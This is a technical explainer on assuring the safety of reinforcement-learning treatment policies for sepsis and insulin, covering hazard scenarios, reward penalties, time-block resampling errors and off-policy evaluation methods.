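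The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also narrows the term "safety component" to components that their maker intends to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. An AI feature that only saves staff time when they set up an infusion pump would not count, even though the pump is a medical device. The European Commission can also limit particular duties where device law already gives equal protection. More changes may follow from the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which concerns the device rules and the list of product laws in the AI Act.

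England has two clinical risk standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the maker, and DCB0160 to the health organization that installs and uses the system. In the 2018 versions, each party appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with training in risk management, who oversees a hazard log and a safety case. The health organization can't simply adopt the maker's log and safety case, because its own wards, staffing and connected software create hazards that the maker doesn't know about. Both standards cover health IT whether or not it is a medical device, but they rely on sign-off inside each organization. Anyone using them should confirm which version is in force.

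| Place | What the maker must do | What the hospital must do | What can escape outside review |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Meet the device rules, including FDA clearance or approval where required | The FDA's decision support guidance sets no testing duties for hospitals | Software that meets all four conditions, and some that gives a single recommendation |
| European Union | Follow device law now and the AI Act's high-risk duties from August 2028 | Oversee and monitor high-risk systems from August 2028 | Software that is not a device, or that belongs to a class needing no outside assessment |
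| England | Keep a hazard log and safety case under DCB0129 | Keep its own under DCB0160 | Health IT that is not a device, since neither standard requires a regulator's approval |

The regulation of models that hospitals build for themselves is contested. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb argues Congress should write separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He opposes both applying the commercial device rules to them and leaving them unregulated. In the meantime, a hospital can ask for the same evidence from every supplier and from its own developers, because a language model that omits an urgent test does the same harm whether or not it is legally a device.

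### Four dangerous decisions

The next step after defining the intended use is to list the hazards. Habli and colleagues observe that technical work on AI safety often examines properties such as performance on new data without tracing how a failure would affect a patient. With AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method that University of York researchers published in 2021, users first identify hazards to patients across the whole clinical setting. They turn these hazards into safety requirements for the machine learning component, then gather evidence from data preparation, training, testing and deployment that the component meets those requirements.

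Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician. The team included safety engineers from York and some of the AI Clinician's developers. They had no agreed correct dose to compare with and no realistic simulator for finding the limits of safe treatment, so they looked for decisions that seemed dangerous under almost any view of sepsis care, namely giving far too much or far too little of either drug. Clinicians refined the definitions of these decisions over several rounds, within the limits of what the MIMIC-III database records.

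Two measurements define the patient's condition in the resulting scenarios. Mean arterial pressure is the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, and the traditional target in sepsis is at least 65 mmHg. Central venous pressure is measured in a large vein near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Unsafe decision | Times the condition arose | Clinicians' unsafe decisions |
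|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Low pressure, little or no treatment | Mean pressure below 55 mmHg | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 ml an hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B. High pressure, maximum vasopressor | Mean pressure above 95 mmHg | Vasopressor above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C. Low pressure, probably too little fluid | Mean pressure of 55 or less and central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
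| D. Already overloaded with fluid | Mean pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of fluid gained | Fluid above 240 ml an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Festor and colleagues then compared what clinicians had done at each recorded moment with what the AI Clinician would have recommended. Its share of unsafe decisions was significantly lower in scenarios A, B and D, across a range of blood pressure thresholds. In scenario C there was no significant difference. Their test statistic was

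$$z=\frac{\hat p_{AI}-\hat p_{clin}}{\sqrt{2\,\hat p\,(1-\hat p)/N}}$$

where $\hat p_{AI}$ and $\hat p_{clin}$ are the two shares, $\hat p$ is their average and $N$ is the number of times the condition arose. With only 661 cases and shares near one half, the two have to differ by more than about 5 percentage points before the result is significant. In scenario A, less than 1 point is enough. The result for scenario C is therefore weak evidence that the policy and the clinicians behave alike. The test also treats every decision as independent, although many come from the same patient, so the real uncertainty is larger throughout.

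Across all 984,269 data points, clinicians made 21,489 decisions that fitted at least one scenario. The AI Clinician recommended 20,079, or 6.6% fewer, an improvement from 2.2% to 2.0% of all decisions. (The clinicians' counts in the table add up to exactly 1,000 more than 21,489, possibly because one decision can fit two scenarios.)

### Retraining with a penalty

Because the AI Clinician's original reward counted only survival, a dangerous dose cost nothing in itself. Festor and colleagues added a penalty of 30 points for every recorded decision that fitted one of the four scenarios. They then retrained the policy with Q-learning, an algorithm that works through the recorded steps and adjusts its estimate of each action's worth:

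$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the algorithm's estimate of the total reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and $\alpha$ controls how much one record can change that estimate. The immediate reward $r$ is now −30 for an unsafe decision. As before, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards.

Suppose the algorithm estimates that, in some state, withholding treatment will earn 70 points and a small vasopressor dose will earn 50. The 30-point penalty lowers the 70 to 40, so the policy switches to the vasopressor. If the vasopressor had been worth only 35, the policy would still withhold treatment, because the penalty lowers a dangerous action's score but doesn't forbid the action. The team found by trial and error that 30 points were needed to change the policy's behaviour.

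The retrained policy made 18,929 unsafe recommendations, 11.9% fewer than the clinicians' total. Its estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, partly because the penalty lowers the score. Such estimates need caution because they come from patients whose treatment followed a different pattern. The team concluded that it had improved safety without substantially impairing performance.

That correctly describes the direction of the change, but the change was small. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe recommendations, or about 6%. The four conditions arose at most 158,028 times, so the retrained policy still chose the unsafe action in about 12% of those cases, or more if the conditions overlapped. Festor and colleagues call such decisions "'obviously' dangerous". The counts also come from the data used to train the policy, so they don't establish how it would behave with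 new patients.

The effect is probably small partly because the model gives the same recommendation to every patient grouped into the same state, and some states probably include patients on both sides of a threshold. If only a fifth of the recorded uses of an action in a state were unsafe, the average penalty for that action is 6 points instead of 30, which may be too little to change the recommendation.

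The retrained policy also recommended low doses of vasopressors more often. This could help patients with untreated low blood pressure, but the totals don't distinguish adequate treatment from a token dose. Scenario A counts a decision as unsafe only if the patient receives no vasopressor at all, so a very small dose avoids the penalty even if the patient needs ten times as much.

### How far to trust the hazard counts

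Festor and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear cut-off for low or high blood pressure, so they repeated the comparison at several. A cut-off of 55 catches only severe cases, so scenario A would not flag a policy that left a patient at 58 untreated for hours, although 58 is well below the traditional target of 65. Clinicians increasingly doubt that one target suits everyone, so raising the cut-off would increase the number of reasonable decisions labelled unsafe. Scenarios C and D use central venous pressure, a poor measure of how much fluid a patient has, because the database held nothing closer.

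Clinicians at a major hospital are also unlikely to have made an obvious mistake in more than half of the cases of very low blood pressure. To find out how these patients differed, the team trained a separate model to predict when clinicians would make a decision that fitted each scenario. In scenario A, the patients tended to have less organ failure, lower lactate (a substance that builds up when tissues lack oxygen) and no sedation. Doctors may have tolerated a low reading in patients who otherwise looked fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably remained in the data too, despite the team's efforts to exclude them. In scenario B, a few patients may have needed their blood pressure kept high, for instance to maintain blood flow through narrowed arteries after a brain haemorrhage.

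Justified decisions inflate the clinicians' total, which makes the policy's 12% lower total look better than it is. The policy also learned from those decisions without data on the reasons for them, so it may recommend withholding treatment from a patient to whom those reasons don't apply. In other scenarios, the clinicians may have been wrong. In scenario D, for example, they gave large volumes of fluid more often to patients producing little urine, a common response that can be harmful and may not help the kidneys.

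A list of hazards can also be incomplete. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2020), Jia, Burden and colleagues had already found a dangerous pattern that none of the four scenarios can detect. They trained a different sepsis policy on MIMIC-III and looked at how abruptly it changed the vasopressor dose. These drugs act within minutes, so a sudden increase can cause dangerously high blood pressure or an irregular heartbeat, and a sudden stop can make blood pressure collapse. Among 2,160 test patients, clinicians made the largest possible jump, between no vasopressor and the top dose level, in 57 (2.6%). The learned policy did so in 756 (35%).

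Jia and colleagues then gave the policy information about the latest change in dose and added a penalty for large jumps. The number of patients with such jumps fell to 170, or 7.9%. This was a much bigger improvement than in the AI Clinician study, but the rate was still three times the clinicians' rate. Their definition also missed some large jumps, because the penalty applied only to changes above 0.75 micrograms per kg per minute. If each level is represented by its middle dose, going from zero to the top level is a change of 0.786, but going from the lowest active level to the top is a change of 0.746 and incurs no penalty. The team reported that dose changes became much smoother overall, so the policy probably didn't just switch to large jumps below the threshold.

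The scenarios for the AI Clinician miss sudden jumps in dose because each describes a single moment, and detecting a jump requires comparing two consecutive doses. Jia and Habli worked on both studies, so the later team knew about this hazard and still left it out of the four scenarios. Festor and colleagues name further candidates, such as giving rapid fluid to someone with heart failure or fluid in the lungs, and believe others should extend their list. A practical way to do so is to go through the intended-use statement line by line and ask what happens if each part is false. For example, the patient may not have sepsis, the pressure reading may be wrong, or the doctor may open the recommendation three hours late.

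### Turning one hazard into a pass mark

A hazard can guide testing only once someone has decided what test result would be good enough. They should decide this before the test, because a team that has already seen the results can choose a threshold that makes its system look safe.

Take the untreated low pressure in scenario A. A tempting pass mark is that the system should do no worse than clinicians. On the totals for the four scenarios, the original AI Clinician would have met that standard while making 20,079 unsafe recommendations. An absolute limit is safer, but a limit of zero would fail a system for agreeing with a doctor who had good reasons. A workable version might be:

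*In 300 recorded moments with a mean pressure below 55, each from a different patient whose records the developers did not use, the system never recommends withholding treatment unless two intensive care doctors independently judge that reasonable.*

If the software made no unsafe recommendations in 300 cases, the $3/n$ rule would support an unsafe rate below 1%. Using one moment per patient avoids counting the same person many times. The doctors should see the patient's notes but not whether a recommendation came from the software, and they should mark any dose that is too small to help. The retrained AI Clinician would be unlikely to do well, because its unsafe rate in the training data exceeded 1% in at least one scenario. A rate of 1% or less in every scenario would have meant at most 1,580 unsafe recommendations, and it made 18,929.

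When a system fails, the repair should match the cause. Developers can increase the penalty, though a larger one may distort other recommendations. They can also block unsafe actions during training so that the policy can't choose them. A simpler option is a final rule that withholds any recommendation fitting the scenario and prompts the doctor to assess the patient immediately. This rule catches every case the definition covers, whatever the policy has learned. It also creates a hazard, because a faulty pressure sensor could trigger urgent requests for a patient who is fine, and staff might start to ignore them.

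The hazard, the pass mark and the result then go into the safety case. An entry could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The system recommends little or no treatment for a patient with dangerously low blood pressure |
| Possible harm | Organ failure or death if the doctor follows the recommendation |
| Possible causes | The policy learned from patients near the end of life, the model grouped unlike patients together, or the pressure reading was wrong |
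| Requirement | Below a mean pressure of 55, the system does not recommend withholding both drugs without a documented reason |
| Pass mark | No unjustified recommendation of this kind in 300 patients |
| Evidence | The result, the software version, the patients' records and the doctors' judgements, including disagreements |
| Remaining risk | Patients between 55 and 65, doses that are too small, and reasons that the record doesn't contain |
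| Decision | The name of the clinician who accepted the remaining risk, and the changes that would require a new test |

The row on remaining risk is the easiest to leave vague, and a hospital should read it most closely. If the row names a specific group, such as "patients between 55 and 65", the hospital knows which recommendations its own doctors should review before anyone uses the system.

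## Checking how patient records were turned into training data

A hazard test, which replays recorded care, and learning a treatment policy can both go wrong if the record puts events in the wrong order. Mistakes in converting hospital records into states, treatments and outcomes are easy to miss because the finished table looks tidy. An algorithm trained on a faulty table can learn that a treatment causes the problem that prompted it.

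### Why developers cut records into blocks

Intensive care produces data at irregular times. A nurse might record heart rate every hour and change a vasopressor dose three times in 20 minutes, while the laboratory reports lactate twice a day. A standard Markov decision process needs a state and an action at every step, and it treats all steps as equally long. Developers therefore divide each patient's record into time blocks of equal length. They typically average the measurements within each block and reduce the treatment to a single dose.

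Using fixed blocks also helps with decisions that are missing from the records. A chart shows when a nurse changed a dose, but usually not when the nurse considered a change and decided against it. *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) describes this lack of "do nothing" labels as a primary difficulty in using irregular records. Each fixed block contains a decision, even if it was to leave the dose alone.

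Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 studies that applied offline reinforcement learning to healthcare between 2016 and 2026. Of these, 43 used data that had been resampled, meaning converted to regular intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated unevenly spaced visits as if they were evenly spaced, and one modelled the irregular timing of decisions.

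### How a block can reverse cause and effect

Suppose a patient in intensive care is receiving insulin, and the developers use two-hour blocks.

| Time | Event | Block |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Glucose is 7 mmol/L, with insulin running at 2 units an hour | 08:00–10:00 |
| 10:20 | Glucose has risen to 14 | 10:00–12:00 |
| 10:40 | The nurse increases insulin to 4 units an hour | 10:00–12:00 |
| 11:40 | Glucose has fallen to 9 | 10:00–12:00 |
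| 13:00 | Glucose is back to 7 | 12:00–14:00 |

The middle block has an average glucose of 11.5 and an average insulin rate of 3.3 units an hour, but averaging has removed the order of events within the block. The developers have to decide which block's measurements to pair with that insulin rate, and both obvious choices can go wrong.

The simplest choice is to take the state and the action from the same block. The state is then a glucose of 11.5, but this average includes the 11:40 reading, taken an hour after the nurse acted. The state should describe the patient before treatment, but it now includes part of the treatment's effect. This error, called look-ahead bias, could be severe for vasopressors because they act within minutes. If a patient's mean pressure is 50 mmHg for ten minutes, and a high dose then keeps it at 70 for the rest of a four-hour block, the average is 69. The table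 would show a patient with adequate blood pressure receiving a high dose. A sepsis predictor can have the same fault if its inputs include measurements that staff took only after recognizing the sepsis.

Tang, Yao, Wiens and Parbhoo examined this misalignment in sepsis treatment in *Off by a beat* (2026). Frost and colleagues cite that paper for the recommended repair, which is to describe the patient using the block before the treatment. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use this shifted alignment. If block $k$ runs from time $t_k$ to $t_{k+1}$, then

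$$s_k \text{ uses data from before } t_{k+1}, \qquad a_k \text{ is the treatment given from } t_{k+1} \text{ up to } t_{k+2}$$

The correct code may differ from the incorrect code by a single index, which pairs each row's measurements with the next row's doses instead of its own. A data scientist should check this, which takes only minutes, because a table with one row per block puts measurements and doses side by side and makes it easy to pair them wrongly.

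Shifting removes the look-ahead bias, since the state no longer contains anything that happened after the treatment began. But it also makes the glucose spike that prompted the treatment look like a result of it. In the example, the state before the insulin increase is now the 08:00–10:00 block, with a glucose of 7. The action is 3.3 units an hour, and the next state has a glucose of 11.5. The table therefore shows a patient with normal glucose who receives more insulin and then gets worse.

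This happens whenever staff respond to a measurement within the same block. If the response takes $g$ minutes, the blocks last $b$ minutes and the measurement is equally likely to fall anywhere in a block, the chance that both land in one block is

$$1-\frac{g}{b}$$

for any $g$ shorter than $b$. A 14-minute response has a 77% chance of sharing a one-hour block with its cause and a 94% chance of sharing a four-hour block.

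Frost and colleagues studied 12,238 intensive care patients in MIMIC-IV who received continuous insulin. They found 39,342 cases in which staff increased the insulin after a high glucose reading, with a median delay of 14 minutes, and 2,049 in which staff reduced or stopped it after a low one, with a median delay of 8 minutes. In more than 70% of these cases, the reading and the insulin change fell within a single time block, so the training data showed the change before the reading. The share was already high with one-hour blocks and rose as the blocks got longer.

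The count measures how often the table has the order wrong, but not how much this changes a policy's advice. Some responses in sepsis care are also slower than an insulin adjustment, so the share for fluids could be lower. A team can check this by counting how often a drop in blood pressure and the response to it fall in the same block in its own data.

### What an average hides

Averaging loses information even when the order of events is preserved. Frost and colleagues found that it hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose, because a time block containing one of each can have a normal average. It also merged separate insulin changes into what looked like one decision. Using the highest value also loses information. Sun and Tang represent vasopressor treatment by the highest dose in each block, a common choice, which makes ten minutes at a high dose look the same as four hours.

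Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, showed why this loss can produce wrong conclusions, not just imprecise ones. Clinicians choose treatments partly in response to particular values at particular times. If the table drops those values, the algorithm can't separate the effect of a treatment from the reason for giving it. Schulam and Saria demonstrated this using simulated data with a known true effect of an action. Each measurement had a one-in-five chance of appearing in the record, and the action was more likely when recent values were low. They then averaged the measurements over blocks of 10, 20 or 25 time steps and estimated the effect from each version.

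Averaging the measurements over the two longest time blocks gave the estimated effect the wrong sign, so a helpful action would look harmful. The errors disappeared when the actions no longer depended on earlier measurements, but hospital treatment does depend on them. A model that kept the original measurement times recovered the true effect. The team had averaged only the measurements and kept every action separate, so recording doses precisely would not be enough to prevent the problem.

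How much detail a table needs depends on the decision. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, illustrate this with HeartSteps, a study of phone prompts to exercise. A later version of HeartSteps used a threshold of 150 steps in the preceding 40 minutes. The researchers grouped the minute-by-minute step counts into blocks and measured how often the blocks left it unclear which side of the threshold a person was on. With 30-minute blocks, it was unclear at 33% to 51% of 6,590 time points, depending only on when the blocks started, and with 5-minute blocks, at more than 6%. Adding back the total for the preceding 40 minutes resolved every case.

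For sepsis, this suggests keeping the numbers that doctors act on, such as the latest lactate and the lowest recent blood pressure, alongside any averages. If the data leave out one of these numbers, adding more patients can't make up for it, because a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate from the same incomplete description.

### A trial on virtual patients

To find out whether these distortions make a policy worse, someone has to run the policy. Frost and colleagues did this with a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal studies before human trials. They used 30 virtual patients, split equally between adults, adolescents and children. They assigned 18 to training, six to model selection and six to the final test.

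The team changed the simulator so that each insulin decision stayed in force for a random time between 10 minutes and two hours. A computer agent that was competent but deliberately imperfect treated the virtual patients, and its decisions became the "past records". The researchers prepared these records in four ways:

- The unprocessed version kept the natural time between decisions.
- The interpolated version treated every 10 minutes as a new decision, so a dose held for an hour became six decisions.
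- Two further versions used 2-hour and 4-hour blocks, with the shifted alignment.

They trained three algorithms on each version. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded decisions, while implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning are designed to improve on them without straying far from them. They trained each combination of algorithm and version 50 times, then used the resulting policies to treat the test patients in the simulator.

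Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the original agent when they learned from the unprocessed records. Results were worse with interpolated records, worse again with 2-hour blocks and worst with 4-hour blocks. Every policy trained on 4-hour blocks did worse than the agent whose records it had learned from, and performance was up to 60% lower than with unprocessed records. Implicit Q-learning modestly outperformed the agent when trained on interpolated records, but no other policy trained on resampled records did.

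The poor result for interpolation is surprising, because interpolation keeps events in the right order. Frost and colleagues suspect that a policy with more decisions to make has more chances to err, and interpolation turns a two-hour infusion into twelve separate decisions. A mistake can lead to a situation that the training data don't cover, where another mistake is more likely.

The team also asked whether a developer with only the records would have noticed the problem. They applied fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy evaluation method that trains a model to predict a policy's total reward. The predictions were reasonably accurate for the Q-learning policies trained on unprocessed or interpolated records. For policies trained on blocks, the predicted total reward was 1.5 to 3 times what the policies achieved. The evaluation data had the same distortions as the training data, so the method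 overvalued the actions that the policies had wrongly learned to choose.

This is strong evidence that blocks can do serious damage, but the size of the damage may not carry over to sepsis. The simulator provides only a few measurements, so losing detail from one of them may matter more than it would with 48 variables. The intervals between decisions were random, whereas real staff check unstable patients more often. The AI Clinician also calculates its policy from an explicit table of transition probabilities, a method the trial didn't include. The policies had to act either every 10 minutes or at random intervals of up to two hours, so a policy trained on 4-hour blocks was never tested on a 4-hour schedule, which might have suited it better. A hospital could impose such a schedule, but a patient whose blood pressure collapses can't wait until the next block for treatment.

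Few published policies have been tested in a comparable way. Of the 50 studies in the review, only three had evaluated their models in a prospective human trial. These trials dealt with type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, not sepsis. Two more studies used simulators, and the remaining 45 relied entirely on past records. Since 43 of the 50 resampled their data, at least 38 must have combined resampling with sole reliance on past records, the combination that produced inflated predictions in the simulator.

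### Shorter blocks or natural decision times

If long blocks cause the trouble, researchers could try shorter ones, but ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only 4-hour blocks. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, a recent study of steroids in sepsis, used 24-hour blocks, which gave more complete data but, as the paper acknowledges, could miss rapid deterioration.

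Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They used the same patients for each length, scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step, and tested every policy on data prepared at each of the four lengths. A policy earned 100 points for each survivor and none for a death, so the scores are roughly estimated survival percentages. The clinicians scored 94.1. The table gives results for the more stable of two training methods. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information as the weighted records.

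| Step used in training | Score on 1-hour data | Effective sample size | Score on 4-hour data | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 94.9 | 163 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 94.9 | 162 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 94.4 | 144 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies were the best and most stable overall with this training method, but the advantage is small. On the 1-hour data, the 95% confidence intervals of all four policies overlap, and the highest score is based on an effective sample of only 26 patients. On the 4-hour data, the first three policies are practically indistinguishable. The other training method produced a different pattern.

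Effective sample sizes were smaller with shorter steps. An 80-hour record contains 10 decisions at 8-hour steps and 80 at 1-hour steps. The more decisions there are, the less likely it is that a patient's care matched the new policy throughout, so fewer records contribute much to the estimate of how well it works. A team that shortens the steps to get the timing right may therefore be less able to estimate whether the policy helps. All of these scores come from resampled records, the kind of evidence that was misleading in the simulator, so they can't establish which step length is best for patients, but they are a reason not to accept four-hour steps just because earlier studies used them.

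The alternative is to drop the time blocks and record each decision when it happened. Insulin4RL does this for 12,209 patients by treating every glucose check as a decision point. It labels each decision as keeping, stopping or changing the infusion, based on the insulin rate from 5 minutes before the check to 30 minutes after it, or until shortly before the next check if that comes sooner. Because "keep" has its own label, blocks are no longer needed to represent those decisions.

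The algorithm also has to allow for the time between decisions. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, proposed a framework for this. In a semi-Markov decision process, the value of an action depends on how long it lasts:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\bigr]$$

Here $r$ is the reward collected until the next decision and $\Delta t$ is the time until that decision. Frost and Harris use a discount of 0.999 a minute, so later rewards keep 99% of their value over a 10-minute gap and 79% over a four-hour gap. An ordinary Markov decision process would discount both gaps equally. Frost and Harris trained the same algorithms on the same data with and without this adjustment, and the estimated returns of the policies differed.

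Sepsis is harder to handle this way because no single measurement prompts a change in fluids or vasopressors as a glucose check prompts a change in insulin. Developers would have to agree with clinicians on what counts as a decision point, perhaps a new lactate result, a fall in blood pressure or a ward round. This takes more work than dividing the day into six periods, but the discussion is likely to expose mistakes.

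### A checklist for a clinician and a data scientist

A clinician and a data scientist can begin by comparing the original charts of about 20 patients with the rows that the developers made from them. The sample should include some patients who died and some whose treatment changed quickly. The clinician can judge whether each row describes a patient they would recognize, and the data scientist can trace any strange row back to the code.

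*Text Knows What, Tables Know When* notes that structured data such as laboratory values and medications give relatively precise times. A precise time can still be the wrong one to use, however. A blood test has one time for when the nurse took the sample and a later one for when the result appeared, and a doctor could have acted on the result only after the second. Developers also often fill in missing values with the last known value, so a lactate from six in the morning can look current in the afternoon. Recording each value's age alongside it avoids this.

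Some reasons for treatment are never recorded in the database. Frost and Harris mention visual cues at the bedside, and the steroid study lists clinicians' judgement, decisions about antibiotics and control of the source of infection. A paper in the American Medical Informatics Association's conference programme describes a model that lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose, contrary to resuscitation guidelines. Such a pattern may occur because some of the sickest patients in the records were moving to comfort care.

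The reward needs a clinician's attention because it sets the trade-offs. Some sepsis studies reward only survival, while others add risk scores with varying weights, according to *Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment planning. *Smart Imitator* points out that survival alone gives an algorithm little to learn from, but intermediate rewards can have unintended results. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, gives the example of OVISS, a study of when to start vasopressin in septic shock. Its reward was −20 for a death and +1 for each reduction in the dose of norepinephrine, another vasopressor. Before discounting, 20 reductions would offset the penalty for one death.

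| Item | Questions for the clinician | Checks for the data scientist |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | When could staff first have seen this result, and how fast would they normally respond? | Does any state include data from after the treatment began? How often do a trigger and its response share a block? |
| Missing values | Why might staff not have taken this measurement? | How does the code fill gaps, and how old can a filled-in value be? |
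| Unrecorded reasons for treatment | What did staff know that the chart doesn't show, such as limits on treatment or planned surgery? | Do notes or orders contain the reason? Do the recommendations change without these patients? |
| Outcome definition | Would the patient consider this a good outcome? | Does the data count deaths at 90 days, at discharge or at the end of the extract? What happens to patients whose records stop early? |
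| Reward | Is each trade-off acceptable, including the worst one the numbers allow? | What total does the formula give for real patients who died? Does the policy change with other reasonable weights? |

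## Estimating a treatment policy's benefit from past records

Once the table is sound, developers can ask whether a policy learned from it would help patients. The records lack outcomes for doses that patients never received, so any estimate must rely on patients whose care resembled the new policy, or on a model that predicts what would have happened to the rest.

### Reweighting the recorded patients

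Importance sampling gives more weight to a patient if the new policy would have been more likely than the clinicians to choose the treatments that the patient received.

The probability of a trajectory is the probability of its first state, multiplied at every step by the probability of the treatment and the probability of the patient's response to it. A new policy changes only the treatment probabilities. If we divide the trajectory's probability under the new policy by its probability under the clinicians' policy, everything else cancels and leaves the weight

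$$w_n=\prod_{t=1}^{T_n}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that the new policy chooses the recorded treatment $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the probability that clinicians choose it, and $T_n$ is the number of decisions for patient $n$. Suppose a patient received two treatments that clinicians choose with probabilities 0.5 and 0.2, and the new policy with probabilities 0.8 and 0.6. The weight is (0.8/0.5) × (0.6/0.2) = 4.8, so this patient counts as almost five patients.

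If $G_n$ is the patient's total discounted reward and there are $N$ patients, the ordinary and weighted estimates of the policy's value are

$$\hat V_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n G_n \qquad\qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_n w_n G_n}{\sum_n w_n}$$

The difference matters because most learned policies recommend a single treatment in each state. Such a policy gives that treatment a probability of 1 and all others 0, so a patient's weight is zero if even one treatment in the record differs from the policy's recommendation.

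### How quickly the patients run out

Suppose clinicians chose the policy's treatment half the time at each of 10 steps. The chance that a whole record matches is $0.5^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024, so about 17 of 17,000 patients would match, each with a weight of 1,024. At 14 steps, roughly the average length in the AI Clinician's data, about one patient would match. At 20 steps, the expected number of matches is 0.016, or effectively none.

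The ordinary formula is correct on average but can vary widely between samples. If 25 patients happened to match instead of 17, and all survived with a reward of 100, it would estimate a value of about 151 on a scale that stops at 100. The weighted formula stays within the scale because it divides by the total of the observed weights, but it is biased in small samples. With only one matching patient, for example, its estimate is that patient's outcome.

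Gottesman and colleagues tried both kinds of estimate on a sepsis policy similar to the AI Clinician. The unweighted estimates fell outside the possible range by many orders of magnitude. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their records averaged 3.7 steps, compared with 13 for all patients. Even for a policy that always chose the clinicians' most common treatment, only 167 patients matched. Any estimate from such data mostly describes people with short stays.

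Komorowski and colleagues avoided discarding nearly every patient by evaluating a softened version of the AI Clinician, which chose the recommended treatment 99% of the time and another treatment 1% of the time. Every patient then has some weight, but if the 24 other treatments share that 1% equally, a disagreement still reduces the weight by a factor of about 2,400 relative to an agreement on a treatment that clinicians gave equally often. The result therefore still depends mostly on patients whose treatment matched the recommendations almost throughout.

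The effective sample size measures how far the weights depend on a few people:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_n w_n\right)^2}{\sum_n w_n^2}$$

If one patient has a weight of 50 and fifty others each have a weight of 1, the weights add up to 100 and their squares to 2,550, so the effective sample size is 10,000 / 2,550, or about 3.9. The first patient's survival or death carries half the weight in the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues use "effective sample size" to mean the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which would be 51 here, so a reader comparing two studies needs to know which definition each one uses.

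More patients match the policy if it accepts several treatments in each state. If clinicians chose one of the accepted treatments 80% of the time, about 1,800 of the 17,000 patients would match at all 10 steps. Gottesman and colleagues recommend such policies, and note that doctors may prefer a choice of reasonable options anyway. They also advise staying close to what clinicians already do. This rules out finding a radically new treatment strategy, but past records couldn't have provided enough evidence for one.

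### Fitted Q-evaluation

The main alternative, fitted Q-evaluation, doesn't require whole records to match. It trains a model $Q(s,a)$ to predict the total future reward if a patient in state $s$ receives treatment $a$ now and the new policy chooses every treatment after that. For each recorded step, the algorithm computes a target

$$y_t=r_t+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_e(a'\mid s_{t+1})\,Q(s_{t+1},a')$$

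where $r_t$ is the reward recorded at that step and $\gamma$ is the discount. It fits the model to these targets, recomputes the targets with the improved model, and repeats until the predictions settle. The policy's estimated value is the average prediction for patients' first states under the treatments it would choose there. Q-learning, by contrast, assumes that the best-looking treatment will follow at each step.

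Each step in a patient's record can contribute to the estimate even if the clinicians later departed from the policy. The method also doesn't require estimating how likely the clinicians were to choose each treatment, which can be hard to do. Frost and Harris chose it for their insulin data partly for that reason, and used the same kind of model to estimate the value of the care that patients had received. Comparing these two estimates is fairer than comparing a model's prediction for the new policy with the clinicians' observed results.

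This approach is weak because the model has to guess about treatments that clinicians rarely gave. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes how models trained on fixed records overestimate the reward for unseen combinations of state and treatment, even if the records came from an ideal policy. A policy trained to seek high predicted rewards tends to choose those combinations. Time blocks can inflate the predictions further, as in the insulin simulator.

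Gottesman and colleagues use a rough check that needs only a calculator. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, $m$ is the mortality rate and $T$ is the average number of steps, then

$$V\approx\gamma^{T}(100-200m)$$

With their discount of 0.95, 13 steps and 21% mortality, the clinicians' value should be about 30, and it was. A value of 50 would mean that nobody died. Simulating patients with a model learned from the records gave the new policy a value of about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be less than half as long. The value of 99.5 that Festor and colleagues reported for the AI Clinician is a similar warning sign, since even without discounting it implies that only about one patient in 400 would die.

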